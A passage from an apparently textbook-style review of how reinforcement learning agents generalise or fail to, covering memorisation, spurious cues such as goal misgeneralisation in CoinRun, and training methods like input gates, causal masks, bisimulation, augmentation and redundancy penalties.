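A rule's wildcards show which features it ignores, but finding this out for a neural network usually requires watching what the agent does. Many errors don't show in its behaviour, though, because a wrong value estimate affects the agent's choice only if it changes which action ranks first.

Suppose action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0.6 in every state that matches 1#0. The buffer contains the state 100 but not 110. The table shows three sets of estimates the agent might have for 110.

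| Estimates for 110 | Action A | Action B | Action taken | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1.00 | 0.60 | A | 0 |
| Both halved | 0.50 | 0.30 | A | 0 |
| Only A too low | 0.55 | 0.60 | B | 0.40 |

Halving both values produces the larger errors but doesn't change the agent's choice. The agent will always choose correctly if both estimates are within 0.2 of the true values, which is half the gap between the two actions. With larger errors, the choice depends on whether the errors shift both values together. Memorisation can easily shift only one. For example, if the agent has tried B in many different states and A in only a few, only the value of B carries over to state 110.

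Mistakes can also add up. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an agent that enters unfamiliar states may keep making mistakes for the rest of the episode. In a 100-step episode with a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step, an agent that never recovers acts wrongly in about 37 steps on average, compared with one step for an agent that always recovers at once.

In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) tested how inaccurate values can be before behaviour gets worse. They simulated a robot arm whose shoulder sits somewhere on a circle and whose hand has to reach the centre. Rotating the whole scene does not change the best action, so the network should ignore the angle. They trained networks on deliberately lowered values at four shoulder positions, a quarter turn apart, and tested them at other positions.

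When they lowered the values in the same way at all four positions, the average test return was 0.99 out of about 1, even when some values were 10 too low. When the lowering differed between positions, errors of up to 1 left the training return at 1.0 but cut the test return to 0.68. With errors of up to 10, the test return was 0.23 and the training return had fallen too. So in this task, having the same values in states that differ only in an irrelevant way mattered more than having accurate values. They also prove that, for infinitely wide networks, consistent lowering of any size is harmless if the gap between the best action and the others is large enough.

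### What a tester would see

Value errors that change the agent's choice can produce quite different behaviours. An agent that has memorised state 100 has no useful estimate for state 110, so its action there is close to arbitrary. It may wander, repeat the same actions or stand still.

An agent that relies on a spurious feature looks competent because it moves smoothly and avoids obstacles, but it is following a cue that only happened to go with reward in training. An agent with an over-general rule such as 1## takes action A in both 100 and 101, although A gives no reward in 101. These failures can overlap, since an agent that follows the wrong cue often ignores the right one.

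### Arbitrary actions off the usual path

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an improved version of DQN on Amidar, an Atari game. The player earns points by covering the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. The game is deterministic and always starts the same way, so an agent can score well by following a narrow set of paths. The researchers rebuilt the game so they could change one thing at a time.

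Some tests started the agent in states it could have reached but normally did not, by having it take over from a human player or another agent, or after 10 or 20 random actions. Other tests used states that no player could reach from the normal start, created by filling in up to four segments in advance, moving the player, adding a segment, or removing or shifting enemies.

In one example, filling a single segment cut the agent's score to about a tenth, even though it left the agent at least as close to finishing the level. The agent did worst with filled segments and with random player positions, where it mostly stood still and often failed to cover a single segment before the game ended. Agents trained on these two versions scored 77% and 90% of what the original agent scored in the normal game, so the versions were not too hard to play.

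In the states where the agent did worst, activity in the network's last hidden layer was far from anything seen on the training data. If an over-general rule had caused the failures, the activity would have resembled that for familiar states. Memorisation therefore seems the better explanation.

The agent also overestimated the value of unfamiliar states, and its score was lowest where it overestimated most. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the researchers compared each estimate with what the agent went on to earn. If the agent stands still, even a sensible estimate of what good play would earn counts as an overestimate.

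Varied experience helped most. An agent that began every training episode with 50 random actions scored nearly twice as much from human starts and in all the altered games. When training continued until the normal score stopped rising, scores elsewhere fell slightly. Memorisation through reuse of stored experience could explain the drop, but longer training also changed what was in the replay buffer.

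*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes a way to test, in any task, whether an agent relies on irrelevant details of what it sees. As *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the agent sees the same underlying task through different displays, which combine useful features with decorative ones, and only the decorative features change. If an agent does well on the training displays but badly on new ones, the decorative features must be responsible. The background colours in Ninja are an example of such features.

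### Competent pursuit of the wrong cue

In CoinRun, a Procgen game, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, agents could miss it and carry on to the end of the level. Other agents, trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, ignored the cheese when it was elsewhere and went to the corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

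An agent that has learned to "go right" fails for a different reason from one that memorises. The memorising agent has no rule that works on new levels, so more levels from the same generator should help it. "Go right" works on any new level with the coin at the end, so more of those levels would not correct it. Similarly, if the first and middle bits of a state are always equal in training, the conditions 1#0 and #10 fit every training state equally well. Replaying those states or adding more like them cannot distinguish the two conditions, so the agent needs states in which the bits differ.

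The experiments support this, since agents failed less often when more of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a little variety in the coin's position was enough. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins everywhere else.

Goal misgeneralisation is easy to miss from a score alone. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end collected 59.13% of the coins in a later test. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right collected nearly as many, 55.50%, because it ran into coins on the way. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right past it.

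### Habits that ignore a necessary feature

In CoinRun, the designers of the training levels created the misleading link between the coin and the right-hand end. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that an agent can create such links through its own behaviour. They call this effect policy confounding.

In one maze, the agent observes eight bits, seven for its column and one for its row. Once it has settled on the best route, it stays in the top row, so the row bit never changes and the network can learn to ignore it, in effect replacing it with a #. The researchers then blocked the route and forced the agent into the bottom row, where it needed the row bit again.

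They ran this test and two similar ones with PPO, which learns only from recent data, and with DQN. The PPO agents' returns in the altered mazes rose at first, then fell once the agents had committed to a route. DQN with a buffer of 100,000 transitions performed optimally in both the original and the altered mazes, because the buffer still held data from earlier and more varied policies. In a maze where the agent has to remember a coloured signal, cutting the buffer to 10,000 transitions made DQN's performance decline too, but taking a random action 10% of the time prevented this.

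Old data therefore protected the agent here, because it contained the states that rule out the over-general pattern. Random starts did the same for XCS. The paper presents its mazes as teaching examples and leaves open how common the problem is in realistic tasks.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a corridor task where an over-general rule goes unnoticed because its exceptions are rare, as happened with XCS. The agent must fetch a key at one end and then open a door at the other. The table gives the values of the agent's two actions in the cell beside the door, for a policy that takes the best action 90% of the time.

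| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| With the key | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Without the key | 0.76 | 0.00 |

An agent that ignores the key has to average the two rows. It arrives with the key 99.9% of the time, so the averages are about 0.95 for going left and 1.00 for going right. It therefore goes right, which is correct on nearly every visit. But if it starts beside the door without the key, it still tries the door and gets nothing. With these four values, the averages would favour going left only if the agent lacked the key on more than about 6% of visits.

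Suau trained some PPO agents on raw action values and others on advantages. Both did well in the original mazes, but only those trained on advantages did well in the altered ones. Advantages give rare outcomes more influence on learning. As the policy improves from random to 90% correct, the advantage of going right with the key shrinks from 0.305 to 0.006, while the advantage of going right without it changes from −0.695 to −0.994, so the rare failure has a strong effect whenever it occurs.

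This experiment used policy-gradient agents, so it does not directly show what happens in replay-based Q-learning. In the signal maze, the agents trained on advantages also kept taking more varied routes, which may explain part of their success.

### Why diverse replay helps in unreachable states

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how variety in the replay buffer affects DQN agents in a small grid of four rooms. The doorways, the goal and the agent's starting position varied. Each agent trained on 40 starting states and kept all 500,000 of its transitions in the buffer. The agents differed only in how long they explored: their rate of random actions fell from 100% to 1% over periods ranging from the first 50,000 steps to the whole run.

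Over 100 runs, agents that explored longer had almost the same training scores as those that explored less, but they chose the best action in more of the states they could have reached. They also scored higher from 40 new starting states with familiar doorways and goals, and from 40 with new doorway positions, which no sequence of actions in training could have reached.

The benefit in reachable states is easy to explain, because the agent may have practised in them. For unreachable states, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on a small task in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. An agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and has to move to the centre. Each of the four training levels has a different background colour and starting end.

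An agent that always takes the shortest route sees only four starting positions, one for each colour, so the colour predicts the best action perfectly. If it also visits the other ends, it sees all 16 combinations of colour and position. Colour then no longer predicts the best action, so the agent has to learn from its position and can cope with a white background it has never seen. In the experiment, ordinary PPO agents solved all four training levels but failed on white, while agents that trained from more varied positions did much better.

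The agent does not need the extra states to solve the training levels, but they rule out every pattern that relies on colour alone. In this respect they work like data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples, except that the agent finds the variations by moving around.

Exploration leads a value-based agent to states where it has seldom tried its preferred actions, so the bootstrapped targets there are often wrong. In the four-room task, adding random transitions to a DQN agent's buffer slightly raised its score on new levels, but also raised the average error of its values. A network may have to rely on new spurious features to fit the wrong targets.

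Their method, Explore-Go, is meant to provide the variety without the errors. Each training episode begins with an exploration phase of random length. The agent discards the data from this phase and treats the state it reaches as the start of the episode. It can then learn accurate values by following its own policy from many different states.

The researchers trained agents on 200 four-room levels and tested them on 200 unreachable ones. DQN with Explore-Go did better than a version that kept exploring throughout training, even though that version had tried more of the possible states and actions. Its values were less accurate, which suggests that coverage and accuracy both matter, though the researchers say their results do not fully isolate the trade-off between them.

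The 2023 study also found that with uniform replay, DQN's scores on new starts began to fall after 500,000 steps, as exploratory data became a smaller share of the buffer. When each distinct state-action pair was equally likely to be sampled, these scores kept rising for the full million steps, though the training score was lower. The buffer can therefore contain useful variety that uniform replay samples less and less often.

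More recent work applies the same idea to distillation, which copies a trained policy into a new network. Lyle and colleagues had shown that this could improve the policy's results on new levels. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) study which states to use for the copying in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. In the four-room task, they trained ten copies on states that the agent reached after an exploration phase, then averaged the copies' outputs. The combined policy did significantly better on new levels than the original agent, and collecting the extra data took about 12% more steps.

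### Learning from a fixed buffer

An agent that learns offline has only a fixed set of stored transitions, so it cannot test a doubtful value or find the states that would rule out a wrong pattern. According to Weltevrede and colleagues, Mediratta and colleagues found in 2024 that popular offline methods did no better in new environments than behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions.

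*Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a dilemma that may contribute to policies failing in new states. As in online learning, methods that freely use the values of untried actions tend to overestimate them. Methods that never use these values avoid the error but can be too conservative if the data lack the best actions.

A common compromise is pessimism, lowering the values of actions that the data do not cover. In the robot-arm experiment, if the buffer contains action A in state 100 but not in 110, a pessimistic method may lower the value of A only in 110. The irrelevant middle bit then affects the ranking, and B may rank above A. Pessimism avoids this problem if it treats both states alike, but gaps in real data seldom follow the structure of the task.

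The same study trained an offline method called IQL on data from a single shoulder position. At new positions, it scored 0.49 with data from an expert, 0.34 with mixed data and 0.32 with data from a poor policy. Also training the policy to give the same output for rotated copies of each state raised the scores to 0.98, 0.96 and 0.85. The agent could therefore learn most of what it needed about moving the arm from the original data, but it couldn't learn from that data to ignore the shoulder's angle.

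### Tests that reveal the problem

No single test detects all three failures. The table shows what each one would typically produce.

| Test | Memorisation | Spurious feature | Over-general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New levels from the same generator | Score drops | Score holds up if the cue still works | Score holds up if the ignored feature rarely matters |
| Change only an irrelevant feature | Action may change unpredictably | Action changes if that feature is the cue | Action stays the same |
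| Change only a relevant feature | Action may be right or wrong | Action still follows the cue | Action stays the same when it should change |
| Start in an unusual state | Near-arbitrary actions | Skilful pursuit of the cue | The usual action, even where it is wrong |

The most common test is to run the agent on held-out levels. Procgen suits this test because its levels differ in artwork and object positions as well as layout, as *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains. But if the coin is at the right-hand end of every generated level, the test cannot detect an agent that ignores the coin. Error on held-out transitions cannot detect this either, and it does not measure the agent's actions.

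Changing one feature at a time shows more specifically which features affect the network's output. Suau gave the policy network the same observations with and without the signal bit flipped, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 100,000 training steps, agents trained on raw action values largely ignored the signal except at the start of the maze. For a Q-network, it helps to compare both the action values and their ranking. A shift in values that leaves the ranking unchanged is harmless in that state, but it shows that the network has not learned to ignore the feature completely.

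However, flipping a bit may create a state that could never occur, and a strange response to such a state would prove little. Unusual starting states avoid this problem if the agent could have reached them by another route.

A high score in the training environment does not rule out any of the three failures. Witty and colleagues call success on an agent's usual path "repetition" and rank it as the weakest form of generalisation. In the 2025 distillation study, which used a version of the robot-arm task, policies trained at two, four and eight shoulder positions had almost identical training returns of 1.17, 1.17 and 1.16, but scored 0.39, 0.78 and 1.11 at new positions.

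## Training networks to ignore irrelevant features

Flipping an irrelevant bit after training can reveal that a network depends on it. Several methods aim to prevent this dependence during training, and they differ mainly in how the network learns which features are irrelevant.

### A gate on each input

The closest neural counterpart of a wildcard is an input mask that Senapati and Hanna added to ordinary networks. The mask multiplies each state variable by a gate before the actor and the critic receive it. Each gate g depends on one adjustable number, θ:

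g = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

This formula, the sigmoid function, keeps the gate between 0 and 1. A gate of 0 acts like a #, and a gate of 1 lets the variable through unchanged. Every θ starts at zero, so every gate starts at 0.5, and gradient descent adjusts the gates together with the network's weights. The gates are the same in every state. If only the pattern 1#0 earns a reward, the ideal gates for the three bits are 1, 0 and 1.

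Either the actor's loss or the critic's loss can train the gates, so they need no separate objective. Senapati and Hanna got similar results from both losses, and giving the actor and the critic separate masks worked about as well. But when both losses trained one shared mask, the gates settled on useless values and returns fell almost to zero. Senapati and Hanna attribute this to conflicting gradients. That explanation fits the earlier finding by Garcin and colleagues that critics retain more detail about individual levels than actors do.

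They tested the mask on their 12 control tasks with 40 distractors (irrelevant variables) added. For comparison, an "oracle" agent received only the relevant variables. On average, the gates brought SAC, TD3 and PPO much closer to the oracle's performance. On an easy reaching task, all but two of the gates moved close to 0 or 1. On a harder swimming task, they stayed at intermediate values, although the gates for relevant variables were still higher than those for distractors.

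The test environments for SAC and TD3 had new distractors of the same kinds, but with different offsets and different formulas linking them to the agent's actions. An agent that relied on the training distractors would therefore have done badly. PPO's scores came from training, where the distractors never changed, so its lower scores without gates suggest that distractors also slow learning.

In a smaller experiment, Senapati and Hanna trained DQN on randomly generated tasks with one relevant variable, 20 distractors and two actions, then compared its value estimates with the correct Q-values at 20 evenly spaced states. Over 20 runs, the network with gates had significantly lower errors in most of these states. The result depended on how steep the gates' sigmoid was. Very steep gates could close on the wrong variables and then stop learning.

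A network can still use a variable whose gate is small, since a gate of 0.1 followed by a weight of 10 passes the variable on at full strength. Gates also provide no information about which features matter, so if the first and middle bits are equal in every stored state, gradient descent may close either gate.

### Why distractors slow learning even with unlimited data

With few stored states, some irrelevant bits match the reward by chance, and more data would expose them. Senapati and Hanna show that distractors can also cause trouble when data are unlimited. Their example is a linear model that has to learn

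y = m·x + c

where x is a relevant input with an average of zero. The model also receives a distractor d, a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. It predicts

w₀ + w₁·x + w₂·d

and should learn w₀ = c, w₁ = m and w₂ = 0. To remove any effect of limited data, each update uses the average gradient over all possible inputs. With learning rate η, the updates that involve the distractor are

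w₀ becomes (1 − η)·w₀ − (η/2)·w₂ + η·c
w₂ becomes (1 − η/3)·w₂ − (η/2)·w₀ + (η/2)·c

Without a distractor, w₀ moves a fraction η of the way to c at each step. With a distractor, training adjusts both w₀ and w₂ to fit the constant. Because d averages 0.5, a positive w₂ raises the average prediction just as a higher w₀ would. The model therefore starts to use the distractor at the first update and has to unlearn it later.

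Suppose c = 1, η = 0.01 and all weights start at zero. After 300 updates, w₀ reaches 0.95 in a model without the distractor. In a model with it, w₀ reaches only 0.80, the distractor has a weight of 0.33, and the slowest part of the error shrinks about 15 times more slowly. This model's predictions are still fairly accurate, because the errors in the two weights nearly cancel. But if d later ranges from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, every prediction rises by 0.33. An agent that stopped training at this point would have learned a spurious feature even though it had enough data.

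The effect depends on the distractor's average. If d ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, its weight would stay at zero in this example, so subtracting each input's average would solve the problem. The distractors in the control tasks had random offsets, so a similar effect could have occurred there.

Gates help early in training. In the same example, a model with gates reaches w₀ = 0.90 after 300 updates, and the product of the distractor's gate and weight is only 0.11. A gate of 0.5 halves both the gradient that reaches a weight and that weight's effect on the output, so the distractor's contribution at first grows a quarter as fast. The constant has no gate and can reach its correct value sooner. By 3,000 updates, the models with and without gates are about equal. In Senapati and Hanna's simulations from 50 random starting points, the version with gates consistently converged faster.

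They also argue that the updates tend to close a distractor's gate when its contribution is large. In the example above, however, the gate hardly moves from 0.5, so the linear model does not fully explain why gates went to 0 or 1 in the reaching task. Another likely reason is that each input passes through two links in series, a gate and then a weight, as in the efficient linear network that Warmuth and colleagues studied.

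### Testing each variable's effect

A more deliberate way to build a mask is to test what each variable influences. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), which trains models to predict the reward and the next value of every state variable. To find out whether variable j affects the reward r, it compares predictions made with and without j:

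average of log [ p(r | all variables) / p(r | all variables except j) ]

If this number exceeds a threshold, CBM treats j as affecting the reward. It applies the same test to j's effect on the next value of every other variable. The final mask keeps the variables that affect the reward directly or through other variables. At the railway junction, CBM should keep the train's location, which determines the reward, and the position of the points, which determines the next location. It should drop the train's colour.

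Because CBM removes one variable while keeping all the others, it can detect features that matter only in combination, which the G algorithm can miss. But if two variables always have the same value, removing either one leaves CBM's predictions unchanged, so both look irrelevant.

CBM can also miss features that rarely matter. Suppose the train leaves the junction in one of every 50 stored transitions, and the points are set each way half the time. Without the points as an input, the model gives the correct next location a probability of 0.5 instead of 1 in that transition, so the log-probability falls by an average of log(2)/50, or about 0.014, across all transitions. Wang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.02 for such tests, so CBM would ignore the points. They found that their models tended to miss necessary but infrequent dependencies, much as XCS kept over-general rules whose exceptions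 were rare. They recommend collecting data with varied policies.

CBM was good at ignoring the variables it had masked. In tasks where a robot arm picked up or stacked blocks, Wang and colleagues replaced all the irrelevant variables with random noise that the agent had never seen. CBM's success rate stayed about the same, as did an oracle's. An earlier method did much worse because it keeps every variable the agent can influence, including those of movable blocks that have nothing to do with the task.

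In Senapati and Hanna's comparison, CBM performed nearly as well as the simpler gates on the cheetah and walker robots, which Wang and colleagues had also used, but much worse over the 12 tasks as a whole. CBM's mask can also change during training, and when it does, the agent resets its policy and relearns it from the replay buffer.

### Learning distances between states

CBM needs a state that already consists of separate variables, but a camera image has no single input for a car's position that a mask could keep or remove. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) instead trained an encoder, a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers called a code. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), trains the encoder to give two states similar codes if they have similar rewards and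 lead to similar states. This is a gradual version of bisimulation, the strictest of the grouping conditions described earlier.

DBC draws pairs of transitions from the replay buffer. If their states have codes z₁ and z₂ and their rewards are r₁ and r₂, the loss is

(‖z₁ − z₂‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ·W)²

where ‖z₁ − z₂‖ is the distance between the codes and W is the distance between the model's predictions for the next codes. The distance between two states should therefore equal the difference in their rewards plus the discounted distance between the states that follow.

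Suppose the agent always goes at the junction. The episode ends at either depot, with a reward of 10 at the cargo depot and 0 at the empty one, so the depots' codes should be 10 apart. Junction states with the points set differently give the same immediate reward but lead to different depots, so their codes should be 0.9 × 10 = 9 apart, which is also the difference between their values. Two states that differ only in the colour of the train should have the same code.

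Amy Zhang and colleagues used DBC to train agents to control simulated robots with simple coloured circles moving in the background, and the agents still performed well when natural videos replaced the circles. In a driving simulator with changing light and clouds, DBC agents drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for agents trained with SAC alone. With plain backgrounds, a method that learned to reconstruct the whole image generally did best, so removing irrelevant detail mainly helped when there was a lot of it.

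### When rewards are rare

DBC learns what matters from rewards, which causes trouble if the agent seldom receives any. If every reward so far is zero, an encoder that gives all states the same code has a perfect loss, because the distances and the reward differences are all zero. This is the over-general rule ###. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, prove that, for a fixed policy and deterministic transitions,

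average distance between states = average difference in reward / (1 − γ)

so the codes should move together as the rewards become more alike. The agent then cannot give different states different values, which makes it harder to find the rewards that would separate them.

The policy can cause the same problem even when rewards exist. If an agent at the junction always stops, the episode ends with a reward of 5 whichever way the points are set. Under that policy, the correct distance between the two junction states is zero. An encoder that merges them removes the bit that records how the points are set, which the agent would need to learn when going is better.

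DBC can also fail in the opposite way. Its distances can grow without limit, just as Q-values can, because it bootstraps its target distances from the encoder's own codes. This happened when Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tested DBC on a pole-balancing task that gave a reward only within 1% of the usual range of angles. They solved the problem by limiting the length of the codes, which is much like normalising a critic's features. Ordinary SAC also learned this task, but failed when they added enough noise variables to the state.

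In Mountain Car, the agent needed a curiosity bonus as well as a limit on the codes. The bonus rewards the agent for reaching states that its model predicts badly. Learning improved further when the encoder also had to retain enough information to work out which action the agent had taken. Both additions encourage the encoder to separate states before the agent receives any reward from the environment, but neither ensures that the differences it keeps are relevant to the task.

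A newer remedy has the same limitation. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the actual rewards in the bisimulation distance with predicted ones and proves that the codes then remain distinct even where all rewards are zero. The proof assumes that the predictions contain some random error. Such errors can keep the codes distinct without helping the encoder identify which features will matter later.

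In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the metric's reward difference is too imprecise to distinguish some situations. They also object to its fixed weights for rewards and next states, since their relative importance changes during training and between tasks.

Even a perfect bisimulation is specific to its reward. Amy Zhang and colleagues reused an encoder trained on walking to teach a robot to stand and run, which worked because these tasks depend on the same parts of the state as walking. They point out that the encoder would not work for picking up objects, because it would have learned to ignore them. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) therefore recommends bisimulation for a known reward but not for training that has to serve unknown later tasks.

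### Telling the network what can change

Data augmentation relies on a designer to identify irrelevant features, rather than leaving the network to learn this. The designer chooses changes that should not matter, such as moving an image by a few pixels, and applies them to stored states during training without changing the actions or rewards. If the buffer contains the state 100 but not 110, and the middle bit is irrelevant, randomly flipping that bit each time the learner draws 100 also trains the network on 110 with the correct target.

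Augmentation makes repeated draws more useful. In the earlier example with 100 random bits, replaying the same few states never ruled out the spurious bits. If the designer supplies the missing evidence by giving the 99 irrelevant bits new random values on every draw, 12 draws rule out spurious bits about as well as 12 new states would.

DrQ, the image-based agent in the experiments on the primacy bias, shifts its images by a few pixels in a random direction. Later methods make larger changes. SVEA, for example, can blend each training image with a random photograph in equal parts. It trains the critic on both the original and altered images, but trains the actor only on the originals.

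*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023) combines this kind of augmentation with a learned mask, a small network that dims the pixels it treats as irrelevant in each image. The network learns from the critic's loss and adds only 0.2% to the number of weights. Unlike Senapati and Hanna's gates, the mask can hide a pixel in one state and show it in another, so it works as a conditional wildcard.

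Grooten and colleagues trained agents on six control tasks with plain backgrounds and tested them with unseen videos behind the robot. The table shows the average return.

| | No augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 175 | 481 |
| Mask | 183 | 664 |

The mask hardly helped without augmentation. The background never changed in a way that made it misleading during training, so hiding it had little benefit. Augmentation gave the same stored state a different background each time it appeared, and hiding the background then made the critic's task easier.

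Augmentation can also help with changes it does not imitate. DrQ's augmentation shifts images by a few pixels, yet in an easier version of the test, where a video plays behind the robot, DrQ averaged 763 and SAC 563. Training on shifted images probably makes it harder for the network to memorise exact pixels. It does not prevent every problem with heavy reuse of replay data, since DrQ still benefited from resets.

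In Senapati and Hanna's comparison, MaDi did about as well as their fixed gates with TD3 but worse with SAC. They suggest that MaDi's mask, which depends on the state, may overfit to details of individual inputs. The same variables were also irrelevant in every state of their tasks, so there was little benefit to changing the mask between states.

### When the chosen change does matter

Augmentation does harm if the designer misjudges which features are irrelevant. Suppose action A is worth 1 in state 100 and 0 in state 101, and the designer flips the third bit half the time. If the learner draws both states equally often, half of the inputs showing 100 are altered copies of 101, with a target of 0. The estimate for A settles at 0.5 in both states, as if the agent had learned the over-general rule 10#. If action B is worth 0.6 in both, the agent chooses B in 100 and gets 0.4 less than A would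 have given. Extra updates make this worse by bringing the estimate closer to 0.5.

An augmentation that is safe in one task can be harmful in another. Grooten and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to move its camera towards a red circle on a screen. Random colour changes could teach it to ignore the room's lighting, but they could also hide the only feature that identifies the target. MaDi scored slightly lower with an augmentation that changes colours by passing the image through a layer of random weights than with one that blends the image with photographs. Grooten and colleagues did not test whether changes in the target's colour caused the lower score.

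Even a well-chosen augmentation covers only some of the possible changes. With videos playing on the screen, MaDi received an average reward of 0.74 per step near the end of each episode, more than any other method tested but far below the 1.95 it received in training.

Augmentation works best when the designer knows an exact symmetry of the task, such as the rotation in the robot-arm experiment by Weltevrede and colleagues. Designers seldom know an exact symmetry for natural images.

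### Learning to predict the next state

Self-predictive learning needs neither frequent rewards nor a list of harmless changes. An encoder φ turns each state into a code, and a second network, T, predicts the next code from the current code and the action. The loss is

‖T(φ(s), a) − φ(s')‖²

and during each update the learner treats φ(s') as fixed. Every stored transition therefore provides something to learn, even if its reward is zero. The actor and critic use the code as an input.

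Song and colleagues argue that heavy reuse damages such an encoder as well as the critic. Their method, R2R2, adds a penalty for redundant features. For each pair of features i and j, it multiplies their values in every state of a batch, adds up the products and divides by one less than the number of states. The result is C_ij. With d features, the penalty is the average squared result over all pairs:

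sum of C_ij² over all i ≠ j, divided by d(d − 1)

In the earlier example of rank collapse, two features equal (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) in three states. Multiplying the two features in each state and adding the products gives 2 + 8 + 18 = 28, so C is 14 and the penalty is 196. If the second feature were 1, −2 and 1 instead, the products would be 1, −4 and 3, and the penalty would be zero. The critic could then vary its values for the three states more freely. A separate term penalises any feature that varies too little between states.

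Similar penalties in computer vision first subtract each feature's average, but Song and colleagues leave the features uncentred. They reason that self-predictive learning tends to find patterns that persist from one state to the next, and the most persistent pattern has the same value everywhere. If a feature equals 5 in every state, centring turns it into zeros. A centred version did worse on a task with a simulated dog, and on a humanoid task its effective rank fell during training almost as it did without the penalty.

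The theoretical argument is less convincing than these results. A feature with the same value everywhere cannot help distinguish states. If only the penalty uses centred features, the actor and critic still receive the original features, including their averages. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a network could restore a lost constant by itself, but argue that this would make learning less efficient.

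R2R2 was tested on 11 control tasks. Each score in the table is relative to the same base algorithm at a replay ratio of 1. TD7 is an actor-critic algorithm with self-predictive learning. SimbaV2 is a recent actor-critic algorithm to which self-predictive learning was added.

| Algorithm at a replay ratio of 20 | Without R2R2 | With R2R2 |
|---|---|---|
| TD7 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| TD7 with layer normalisation | 0.88 | 1.10 |
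| SimbaV2 with self-predictive learning | 1.34 | 1.38 |

R2R2 helped TD7 more under heavy reuse, improving its score by about 22% at a ratio of 20 but only 6% at a ratio of 1. It let TD7 benefit from the extra updates, but TD7's score had not fallen as the ratio rose even without R2R2. The version with layer normalisation gives clearer evidence that R2R2 prevents losses from heavy reuse, because that version's score did fall without it. For SimbaV2, adding self-predictive learning raised the score from 1.20 to 1.34, a larger gain than adding the penalty afterwards.

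### Whether less redundant features are more relevant

A redundancy penalty measures how features relate to each other, not to reward. Two independent noise variables, each equal to +1 or −1 at random, incur a penalty close to zero and also satisfy the other term, which requires features to vary. A robot's position and speed may both be essential, but they still incur a penalty if they tend to rise together.

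Self-prediction removes some irrelevant features. A distractor that takes a new random value at every step does not help predict the next code. But a cloud that drifts steadily across the sky is easy to predict, as is a distractor that the environment computes from the agent's action. An encoder can lower its prediction error by representing such features, even if they don't affect reward. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) says that self-predictive codes for images typically contain both useful and irrelevant information, and adds a bisimulation loss to remove the irrelevant part.

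The rank measurements for R2R2 don't show whether its features are relevant either. On one humanoid task at a ratio of 1, R2R2 lowered the effective rank from 76.5 to 65.0, which Song and colleagues interpret as removing redundant signals. At a ratio of 20, it kept the rank higher than it would otherwise have been, which they interpret as preserving useful detail. Both interpretations may be right, but then either a lower or a higher rank can be an improvement, so rank alone can't be used to test relevance. A more direct test would add distractors and measure how much the codes change when only the distractors change.

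R2R2's results are therefore better evidence that it reduces rank collapse than that it reduces memorisation. A network needs varied features to learn a pattern such as 1#0, but it can also use them to memorise a list of states.

### What each method assumes

The methods suit different tasks because they make different assumptions about relevance.

| Method | Source of information about relevance | Can relevance depend on the state? | Inputs tested | Test under new conditions |
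|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senapati and Hanna's gates | Actor or critic loss | No | Separate variables | New distractors of the same kinds, for SAC and TD3 |
| CBM | Tests of what affects rewards and transitions | No | Separate variables | Unseen noise in irrelevant variables |
| DBC | Rewards and predicted transitions | Yes | Images | Unseen backgrounds and related rewards |
| Data augmentation | The designer's choice of changes | Only if the designer varies them by state | Images | Unseen backgrounds |
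| MaDi | Critic loss, with augmentation | Yes | Images | Unseen backgrounds |
| R2R2 | None beyond the critic and self-prediction | Yes | Mainly joint measurements | None in the main experiments |

A fixed mask is the simplest choice when the same variables are irrelevant in every state, as in the tasks of Senapati and Hanna. It cannot help with the multiplexer, where every bit matters for some inputs. A mask that depends on the state could hide the unselected data bits, but producing it would first require learning how the address selects a data bit, which is most of the original problem.

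The tests under new conditions mostly changed features that were irrelevant by design. They can show whether an agent still relies on such features, but not whether it has also learned to ignore features it needs. An agent that had learned to ignore the coin in CoinRun would pass a test that changed only the background. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that an encoder may discard information that seems unrelated to the task but is needed for safety in a situation the agent has never met.

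These experiments also do not show how much the methods reduce memorisation when data is heavily reused. None of the studies that added distractors varied the replay ratio, and Song and colleagues varied the ratio without adding distractors. Gates might help more at a ratio of 20, where a network has more time to fit incidental details, or they might make little difference if the main problem is value divergence.
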